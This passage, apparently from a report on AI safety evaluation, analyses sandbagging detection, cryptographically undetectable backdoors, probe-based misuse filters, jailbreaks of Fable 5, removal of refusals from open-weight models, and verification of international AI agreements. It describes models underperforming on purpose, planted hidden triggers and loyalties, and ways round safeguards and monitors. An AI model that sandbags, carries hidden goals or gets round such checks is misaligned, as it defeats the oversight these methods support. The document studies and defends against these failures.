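Reading transcripts failed to show that Cedar was underperforming on purpose, largely because it made the same kinds of mistake as a genuinely weak model. Automated analysis found signs of deliberate underperformance almost anywhere. For example, one AI agent thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test was suspiciously close to half.

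The blue team could have done better by trusting its probes, which pointed to Cedar more clearly than any behavioral method did. The team had trained the probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to play an honest character from those of a model told to play a dishonest one, but it couldn't be sure what they were detecting. The red team had also agreed not to train its models against internal detectors, so probes would probably do worse against a developer determined to cheat.

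Training on one correct answer was the most useful method, although it couldn't always separate sandbaggers from harmless models. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't need to know whether a low score was deliberate if it can train the model, test it again and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detecting it as a separate, harder problem.

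Relying on that recommendation alone would be risky. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The training also has to match the hidden task. Training on other tasks revealed Cedar's broad underperformance but not Oak's. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on hacking challenges. A developer would therefore need a correct example for every dangerous ability it wants to rule out.

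Later work hasn't produced a dependable shortcut. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models whether they were sandbagging. An ordinary Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights wrongly confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and a smaller Llama on 6. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a test that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so a score of 10 suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions, and the test did not catch them. Cedar would pass this test as well, since imitating a weaker model does not require scoring below chance. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained to distinguish sandbagging models from their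 originals also flagged 99% of examples from models with harmless extra training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The blue team might have won with better methods and more time, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden behavior is undetectable by any efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A backdoor is a behavior that a secret trigger switches on. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a program that approves or rejects loans, and the company wants to sell approvals.

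The simplest version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a step to the program that checks whether a few minor digits of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, are a valid signature on the rest. If they are, the program approves the loan. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. A bank that can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the backdoor changes the result.

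This works for any model, but the proof covers only inspectors who can see the model's answers and not its weights. An inspector with the weights might notice the step that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the inspector may see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used to start training. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and contain a pattern that works as the trigger. Finding the pattern would mean solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient method can solve. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find it.

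This stronger proof covers two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through random waves and trains a simple classifier on the result. The other is a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend the proof to large language models. Someone has to plant the backdoor deliberately, and they did not show that one could arise by accident. The result therefore matters most to a buyer or a treaty inspector who doesn't trust the developer. It is less worrying for a developer inspecting its own model, because the developer can choose the random numbers used in training and keep a record of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a distrustful client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

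Many backdoors come from poisoned training data, in which the attacker pairs inputs that contain a trigger with a bad answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a network can learn the trigger from those examples, an inspector with the same number of labeled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger that is too hard for such an inspector to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. But an inspector who suspects nothing has no examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to attackers who write the trigger directly into the weights.

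### Estimating what sampling cannot see

An inspector who has a model's weights can sometimes estimate the probability of an output that no test has produced. Wu and Hilton tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. They chose words that each model produced with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these words to appear even once in random sampling.

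The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare word and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose the word appears once in a million ordinary inputs, but in half of the inputs tried by the search. Each appearance in the search then counts as two millionths, so the average over all the inputs tried is one in a million. The method fails if the search never finds an input that produces the word, as happens when a trigger is well hidden.

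Another method can make an estimate even when none of the sampled inputs makes the model produce the word. It splits the model's final activations on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if the parts were independent. The 65,536 inputs then yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the word. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling. It could in principle give warning of a failure that nobody has managed to trigger, though the parts are not independent and the estimate can be very inaccurate.

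Progress since then has been more in accuracy than in model size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) still used models with one, two and four layers. Its new method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized far more, the older recombination method did better because it tends to guess too high. A safety inspector might well prefer it for that reason. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculated a network's average output without running any inputs through it, by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. In some cases this beat sampling by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks were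 untrained, with random weights.

All these methods need an exact description of the inputs and of the output that counts as a failure. "The next word is X" is exact, but nobody has a formula for "this answer would help someone build a weapon". Like the rule of three, an estimate for ordinary inputs, however accurate, is also unreliable when users choose their own inputs.

### Proofs built from mechanisms

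A proof would go further than an estimate, because it covers inputs nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved facts about 151 tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention layer and no MLP. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them can be checked, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

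The researchers then looked for shorter proofs. They had found that the networks put more attention on larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof can check a much smaller set of cases and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
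| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the mechanism cut the work by a factor of about four million and still gave a strong guarantee. However, the guarantee weakened as the proofs got shorter, because the explanation was not exact. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network usually cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. In a network with many layers, this allowance could quickly make the guarantee worthless.

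Even the 95.3% guarantee would be far too weak for a dangerous capability. It allows errors in 4.7% of uses, or 47 million in a billion. Passing 10,000 random tests without an error would lower that limit to 300,000, though with 95% confidence rather than certainty. Both limits apply to average performance on random inputs, and a proof that rules out a jailbreak would have to cover the worst input. For now, proofs about average performance may be more useful for grading explanations of a network, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

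### How developers word the claim

Developers can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so the wording of their conclusions matters. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model as the company's first at that level. A developer can say "cannot rule out" without proving that the capability is present or absent, so it can act before the evidence is complete. This is sensible when missing a dangerous capability would do much more harm than a false alarm.

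In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It also acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible because a model can help greatly with known methods and still fall short of a threshold for new ones. But the strength of the judgment that Mythos 5 lacks the CB-2 capability depends on how hard the evaluators tried to find it and how close the model came to the threshold.

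A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is easier to judge if it states how the model was tested, which scores would have caused concern and when the tests will be repeated. For example, a developer might report that experts with 500 hours, a stated set of tools and permission to train the model completed 4 of 40 tasks. The developer might add that it would have treated 12 as a warning and 20 as crossing the threshold. It could then promise to repeat the tests within four months, or sooner if a new tool or training method raises scores on similar tasks.

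## Checking safeguards against misuse

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability has to keep it from people who would misuse it. In 2026 Anthropic offered one base model as Mythos 5 for selected organizations and as Fable 5, with stricter safeguards, for the public. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model pointed out several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and that the company responded by shutting Fable 5 down.

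Fable 5 returned two weeks later with a new filter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a new one. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the safeguards had a real gap, but it gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. An assessor has to measure both how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how much they gain by doing so.

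### Testing each layer

A model can have up to four layers of protection against misuse: limits to its knowledge, trained refusals, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on the user's account.

A model can't pass on knowledge it never acquired, so assessors test for dangerous knowledge with questions written by experts. But a model can score well on a badly designed test without having much of that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer got 46% on a standard four-option test of biology relevant to weapons, where random guessing would get about 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Nobody can read a full list of a model's knowledge from its weights, so assessors learn only about the topics their questions cover.

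Assessors test refusals by making harmful requests in many wordings and settings. Whether a model refuses can depend heavily on the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes tests in which the model, while operating a computer, gave harmful help that it rarely or never gave in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its usual training was probably less effective in that setting. The refusals in text were not enough to tell whether the model had learned to avoid the harm or only to refuse in situations like those it was trained on.

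Filters are separate programs or probes that screen for harmful requests and answers. Assessors measure how often a filter flags ordinary traffic by mistake, and they look for misses by having skilled people try to get harmful content past it. Because neural networks are opaque, nobody can list the inputs that would get past a filter, so one that has withstood a thousand hours of attack may still fail in the next hour.

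Account checks determine which users are subject to the filters. Anthropic, for example, reduces blocking for security professionals whose credentials it has checked, while the filters may interrupt other users' work, such as analyzing malware. To test these checks, an assessor could apply with false credentials or see how easily a banned user can return. Interpretability hardly helps here, because the uncertainty is about the user, not the model.

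The assessor also has to test the layers together, because a disguise that gets past the model's refusals may fool the filter too.

### Probes in deployed systems

Internal inspection currently helps most with the filters. A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

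Researchers at Anthropic built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation while Claude is answering. If the score is high enough, a filter model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the filter model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. The new system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a filter model on every conversation. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%, which is half the rate assumed in the earlier example of a provider with ten million queries a day.

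To look for attacks the system would miss, people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found one such attack, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for a similar system without a probe and 0.019 for the previous generation.

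One success is too few to establish that the probe made the system harder to break. If the new system were only as hard to break as the one without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce one success or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as hard to break as the previous generation, the chance would be about 12%. These attempts also don't represent the best attackers. Experts outside the reward program found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the system without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

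The better evidence that the probe adds something comes from about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. When set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Combining it with a filter model worked better than combining two filter models, because the probe and a filter model shared fewer errors than two filter models did. Having fewer shared errors would also make internal inspection valuable in a search for hidden goals, although this probe was used to detect harmful conversations. But the attackers had not been trying to fool this probe.

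Cyberattacks are a harder case because harmful requests resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several probes with language models used as filters. The table shows results for a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Input | Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
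|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Direct requests for attacks | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
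| Attacks that a language model disguised as stories | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages its score over the whole text. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token input makes up about 0.01% of that average. The selected probe instead takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. Taking the highest score can also produce many false alarms, since a longer text has more chances to trigger one. One of the other probes flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

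The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model filter. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was also introducing probes to flag cyber misuse of Claude in real time.

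Amodei hoped that looking inside models would let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. These probes fall well short of that. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Probes give developers a filter that takes little compute and makes different errors from other filters, but developers still discover its gaps by trial and error.

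### The refusal finding

A safeguard that researchers understand may also be easier to remove. In 2024 Arditi, Nanda and colleagues found that refusal in many open-weight models depended on one simple internal feature. Others used this finding to make versions of these models that no longer refuse.

Such versions are now common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the firm 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original versions without refusals, produced by this and other methods, on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them easier to run on ordinary computers. Removing an original does little once copies exist. The counts are approximate because an AI model classified the entries without a human check and the search left out other sites and private copies.

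The case that interpretability made matters worse rests mainly on what happened after late 2025, when someone automated the method for removing a model's refusals. People no longer needed to understand a model's internals to use it. Producers had released about 89 original modified models a month over the previous 22 months, and they released about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Roughly half of those later models were made with the automated tool. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

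But the practice was already growing more than a year before the finding. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which counted differently, found that the number of newly created models of this kind rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Ordinary further training could already remove refusals with little compute. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing protections against tampering, and even training on harmless text can weaken a model's safeguards.

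The number of versions is also a poor measure of the harm, because someone planning an attack needs only one capable model that will help. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using these models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, as the models became easier to install. It classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious.

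On this evidence, the finding made removing refusals faster and easier, but it probably helped few people who couldn't have removed them another way. It could still have done harm by shortening the time between a model's release and the first version without refusals, or by leaving more of the model's abilities intact than further training does. These counts aren't enough to tell whether either happened.

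### Whether to publish

When researchers publish a weakness they have found inside a model, developers learn not to rely on the affected safeguard, but attackers learn how to defeat it. If the researchers keep quiet, developers may go on trusting the safeguard while others find the weakness. The refusal finding gave developers good reason to treat refusal as a weak safeguard, and it would have been hard to convince them without evidence that others could check.

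Software researchers often report a flaw to the maker first and publish it after a repair. That can work for a closed model, because the developer can change the filter for every user at once. Anthropic now has a program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. But developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, delaying publication can protect only those not yet released, and only if developers can build better safeguards in the meantime.

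Researchers can also publish only part of their work. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code for an experiment on dangerous knowledge but withheld the documents they had removed from the training data. For interpretability results, it seems reasonable to publish the general finding and its implications for defense while holding back tools that automate an attack. Withholding such a tool would not have kept the refusal method secret for long, since other people could write one. But the surge in new versions came about 17 months after the finding, and only after someone had written the tool.

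### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another, they used a small classifier to check some of the documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

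The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

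However, filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but every defense failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. An attacker who can find the right documents may therefore get around the filter, although a model that only repeats those documents gives the attacker little new.

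The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little. They think good training data may be harder to get, since other researchers spent more than $200,000 building the tests and documents used in the experiment. But a state or a well-funded group could afford that.

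Filtering probably works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Cyberattacks look like a difficult case because a model that can find and repair software flaws has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at defense.

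### Closed and open weights

The developer of a closed model controls the computers it runs on. The developer can apply a probe to every request, keep users from seeing the activations, and retrain the probe when someone finds a way around it. Better interpretability would make these probes more accurate with little added computation.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the probe out. A company that hosts the model for others could still use one, but its malicious customers could move elsewhere. For open-weight models, interpretability is therefore useful mainly before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish the weights. An assessor should then test versions of the model altered in ways a malicious user could alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing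 open-weight models after they have been deliberately trained to be harmful.

Inspecting the weights could add to this test by showing whether dangerous knowledge is absent or only hidden, but O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied the difference. Their defense doesn't depend on reading the network, because developers can examine the training data directly. Anything researchers learn about the safeguards inside an open-weight model is equally useful to people who want to remove them.

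According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. If a closed model has a dangerous capability today, an open-weight model may have it within a year, and its users could switch off any probe. A good misuse filter on the closed model may therefore delay misuse by only months, unless developers of open-weight models keep the capability out of the weights or other defenses improve in that time.

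## Verifying an international agreement on AI

A developer's safeguards apply only to its own models, so the danger remains if a rival country trains an equally capable model without them. Governments could agree on common limits, but each would worry that others might cheat and pull ahead. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs and to test every large model for weapons ability before wide use. Inspectors from each country would then have to check the other's data centers without learning its secrets.

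### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims. If all four are true, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale, which they define as using thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

1. The state did the computing it declared. If it reports training a model with certain code and data, that code and data really produced the model.
2. The declared models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a low score on a test of weapons ability.
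3. The known data centers did no other large job.
4. The state has no hidden data centers, and no large collection of chips scattered over smaller sites.

A cheater will falsify the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch a false declaration, an unreported job or a hidden data center 90% of the time, but a forbidden property only 20% of the time, the deterrence formula should use 20%.

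Opacity mainly affects the second claim, because checking it requires knowing what the model can do or what it aims at, and neither state can read that from the weights. Baker and colleagues explain how to run a test securely but leave open which tests would measure the danger. Checking the other claims doesn't require understanding the weights. For the first, an inspector can take a version of the model saved partway through training, rerun the next stretch with the declared code and data, and see whether the result roughly matches the next saved version. The third requires counting operations, and the fourth requires finding chips.

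Inspectors who cannot read a model can partly compensate by checking how a state trained it, but random checks are likely to miss small changes. If a state falsified 5% of the segments of a training run, 45 random checks would have about a 90% chance of exposing it, but if it falsified only one segment in 10,000, even 100 checks would have about a 1% chance. Even a training run that the state declared honestly can produce a model with a goal that nobody intended.

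### A computing account

For the third claim, inspectors can compare the work a data center could have done with the work its owner declared. Take a center with 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can do

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}$$

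operations. If the state declares one training run of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about a fifth of the capacity is unexplained. That is as much work as 2,000 of the chips could do in the whole period.

The gap doesn't prove that the state cheated, because the 40% is an estimate. If the chips averaged 32%, they could have done only about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors to narrow this down. Secret work would make the chips draw more power than the declared run needs, or make that run seem oddly slow. If the readings are still ambiguous, the inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and finally demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty.

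Even an account that balances perfectly shows only that the chips had no time for another large job. It doesn't describe the model. AuditBench, for example, planted hidden behaviors in models with 70 billion weights, in some cases by training them on 40,000 documents. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, planting a behavior took about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The data center in the example could do that in about four seconds, which is too short a gap for a power meter to detect over 90 days.

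Unexplained computing also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then in two years the unexplained fifth will be enough to train a model about as capable as the declared one today. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could stop developers from ever reaching a given level of ability. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before others catch up.

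### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking all four claims, and call each one a layer. The table gives their July 2025 assessment.

| Layer | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data produced a model, through certificates that the chips sign | Some features are common, but probably not secure enough against a state |
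| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the amount of computing fits the declared work, with reruns to check the declarations | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an employee knows about and will report | Nearly ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
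| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what employees say | Nearly ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any violation that spies or intercepted messages reveal | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

Chip features would show most clearly what a chip did, since verifiers using any other technical layer have to infer this from outside. But individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because both states can vet them separately from the chips.

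The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret violation might involve many potential witnesses. A state could reduce that number by using a small, closely watched team or by letting AI do more of the work. Witnesses are especially valuable for the second claim because an engineer who helped plant a hidden loyalty knows about it even if no test would reveal it, although nobody can report a goal that arose by accident.

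The six layers are therefore less independent than assumed in the earlier estimate, which combined six 30% chances into 88%. If the violation is a dangerous goal that nobody planted, the three layers that rely on people are unlikely to find it. The three technical layers depend on tests of the model, and a model that recognizes one test may well recognize the others. In the worst case, the chance of finding the goal falls to 30%, the same as for a single layer.

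Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes one such limit, which would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely within the group but only very slowly with the outside. A connection of 4 megabytes a second can carry about a million tokens of text each second, so the chips could still answer users. But if several groups were training a model with 100 billion weights together, each full exchange of updates would be about 200 gigabytes and take 14 hours. Newer training methods need far less communication, so the limit would have to take them into account. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code.

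### Rules that do and don't require reading the model

How much opacity matters to a treaty depends on its rules.

| Rule | What inspectors check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a computing cap | The computing account, and the search for hidden chips | A smaller model turns out to be dangerous |
| Every large model takes an agreed test | That the tested weights are the ones in use | The test misses the danger |
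| No model predicts text better than an agreed score | The model's score on an agreed text | The model gains abilities in later training |
| No ability to help build weapons | The best results that skilled testers can get | Someone finds a better way to draw the ability out |
| No hidden loyalty to a government | The results of an audit for hidden goals | Nobody tries the situation that triggers it |

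Inspectors can enforce the first three rules without understanding the model, but the last two are closer to what governments fear. A treaty could address some of those fears with rules about how developers make models. For example, it could require developers to remove certain documents from the training data instead of banning models that know about weapons. Inspectors could check most of the data, but they could miss a few forbidden documents because a state can train on those with very little computing.

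The third rule has become a serious proposal. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for shared limits based on them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

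$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

and a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a set score until their ability to monitor models reaches a specific milestone. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date.

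Companies can compare scores if they use the same text and split it into the same tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft did both, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. But the text was OpenAI's internal code, which the company would be very unlikely to share with a Chinese inspector. Two states would need a text that they both trust and that neither can study in advance.

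A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the newsletter, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki acknowledges this gap.

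A limit on perplexity also works better among companies that want to cooperate than between rivals, because a state that had passed the limit could make its model predict badly during the test. Inspectors would have to rerun part of the training and measure perplexity during the rerun, so even this simple rule depends on checking the first claim. The limit is still a useful addition to a cap on computing, because it detects gains from better algorithms as well as from larger data centers.

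### What each side must reveal

Giving inspectors more access lets them verify more, but it also exposes more of the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues want states to declare their models' weights, training data and code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. To protect these secrets, Baker and colleagues propose examining the model inside a sealed computer cluster. The inspectors supply and run the machines, while the host guards the room and controls what leaves it, which might be only a "pass" or "fail" result.

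Releasing only pass-or-fail results protects the weights well. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, and a million such results reveal at most a million bits. A short secret, such as a training trick that fits in a paragraph, is harder to protect. The two sides also have to decide whether the host may see the test questions. Seeing them would let the host prepare the model, but otherwise it can't be sure what information the questions extract.

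Sealed clusters suit fixed tests better than searches for hidden goals, because auditors searching for hidden goals keep coming up with new questions. Baker and colleagues would allow people or AI agents to test repeatedly inside the cluster, but people are more likely than AI agents to carry secrets out. Opacity therefore makes inspections more intrusive. If a fixed program could reliably read a model's goals, the host would have to reveal only the result.

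Even in their own countries, AI companies limit outside evaluators' access, which thezvi attributes partly to a wish to protect intellectual property. A rival state can expect even less access.

Arms control gives some reason to think an AI agreement could be verified. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although the information could have helped an attacker. Nuclear inspectors accept constant escorts, and when a state refuses to cooperate, others tend to presume it is cheating. AI chips, like nuclear material, are hard to make. Few companies can make them, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. They also point out that states willing to admit inspectors could start counting chips immediately with existing technology.

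The comparison with nuclear material works less well for the models themselves. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a two-terabyte disk, and copying it leaves the original in place. Even an inspector who has a complete copy of a model may not know what it can do, whereas the purpose of 8 kg of plutonium is clear to an inspector who finds it.

### An AI as inspector

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI trusted by both states could examine each side's models and report only its conclusion. It could investigate anything suspicious, as a human auditor would, and the states could erase its memory afterward. If this worked, inspectors could get an answer to a complicated question without learning the host's secrets.

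But China and the United States would first have to trust the AI inspector, which raises the original problem again. Each would want to know that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other, and neither could find out by reading its weights. Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

The states could train the inspector together, using open code, agreed data and random numbers that both supplied. This would make deliberate tampering much harder. The inspector could still develop goals by accident, or tend to side with the model it was inspecting, as some of the AI analysts did in the Hugging Face investigation.

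Each state could instead send its own AI into the sealed cluster. The host wouldn't have to trust it with secrets, since almost nothing could leave. But if the AI reported a violation, the host could say the report was made up, and other governments would have no way to judge. The AI would have to produce evidence that anyone could check, such as an input that makes the model misbehave. Such evidence would help to prove a violation, but if the AI reported none, both states would still have to trust its judgment.

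Scher and Thiergart also consider training all models to refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. Inspectors would again have to verify something about the model's inner workings, in this case that the refusal is real and will last.

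### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments are far from doing any of this. The recent push for limits came from the AI companies. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down and acknowledged that compliance abroad would be hard to check.

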